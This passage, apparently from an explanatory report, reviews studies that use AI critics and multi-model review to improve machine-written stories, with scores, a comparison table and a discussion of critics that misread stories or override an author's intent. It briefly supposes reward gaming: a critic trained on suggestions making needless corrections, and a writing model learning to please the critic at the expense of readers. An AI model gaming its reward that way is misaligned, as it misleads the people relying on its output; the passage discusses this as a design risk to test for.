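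GPT-4o rated stories by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on five criteria, and the average score rose from 3.54 out of 5 for a single draft to 4.00 after review. Scores for single drafts also varied about four times as much as scores for reviewed stories, so part of the gain may come from fixing failed stories. A version in which copies of the model read one another's evolving drafts reached 3.84. Scores fell when the team used more than three copies.

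Nine students also scored the reviewed stories, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.61 and 0.69. But they didn't rate the single drafts or the other methods' stories, so no human ratings show whether review improved the stories. The novelty measures compare stories with about 1,000 classic science-fiction books, which doesn't test whether the three copies' stories became more alike. Review takes about nine times as much computing as a single draft. Writing nine drafts and choosing the best would take about the same amount, but the team did not compare the two.

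The next table separates what each project trained from what it did when someone used the system.

| Project | What the team trained | What happened at the time of use | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP editing prompts | Nothing | A model rewrote faults, guided by examples of writers' edits | Experts preferred writers' edits to the model's, and the model's edits to the drafts |
| WQRM | A judge and an editing model | The judge chose among 20 revisions | Nine writers ranked drafts and revisions |
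| Story feedback | A critic | The critic commented on human-written stories | Five raters scored the comments |
| LLM Review | Nothing | Three copies of a model criticised and revised | Nine students scored only the reviewed stories |

None of these projects trained a model to write better first drafts. Revising at the time of use can still be worthwhile, but it has to be repeated for every story because it doesn't improve the model's later first drafts.

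### When the critic is wrong or wants a different story

A critique can misread the story. In an example from Stahl and colleagues, a couple find a stray dog, advertise for its owner, hear nothing and keep it. An untrained model produced the mistaken criticism that it was unclear why they would advertise if they ended up keeping the dog. A writing model that followed this critique would add an unnecessary explanation, and training on the result would teach it to explain more. The study's reward does not separately check whether a criticism is true, although raters gave the lowest overall score to only 2.8% of the trained model's feedback, compared with 10.7% of Gemini's.

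Vague advice is easier to detect, as the high correlation for specificity suggests, but flattery is harder to deal with. Stahl's team left appropriate praise out of the reward because they could measure it on only one of their collections. Rewarding a critic for its suggestions gives it little incentive to call a story finished, so training may replace empty praise with needless corrections. A developer could test for both problems by giving the critic a mix of stories that experienced editors consider finished and stories with known faults, then counting how often it suggests changes to each kind.

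Rewarding the writing model whenever the critic is satisfied may also teach it to please the critic at the expense of other readers. Readers who haven't seen the comments should therefore compare the draft with the revision.

A sound criticism may still not suit the writer's purpose. One of the collections Stahl and colleagues used consists of stories that teach a moral. An editor who follows the rule "show, don't tell" would cut the stated moral from a fable, though the author may have written the fable to state it. The team acknowledges that its critic reflects the consensus of its annotators, which may not match an author's vision.

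If the writer attached a statement of intent to the draft, the critic could judge the draft against it. For the lighthouse story, the writer might state that the keeper should sound formal and that the ending should remain unclear. The writer also needs to be able to decline a comment and say why. If the writer declines a request to explain the ending, that refusal is useful evidence for training the critic. But an unexplained ending isn't right for every story, so a developer should store the refusal with the stated intent instead of turning it into a general preference pair.
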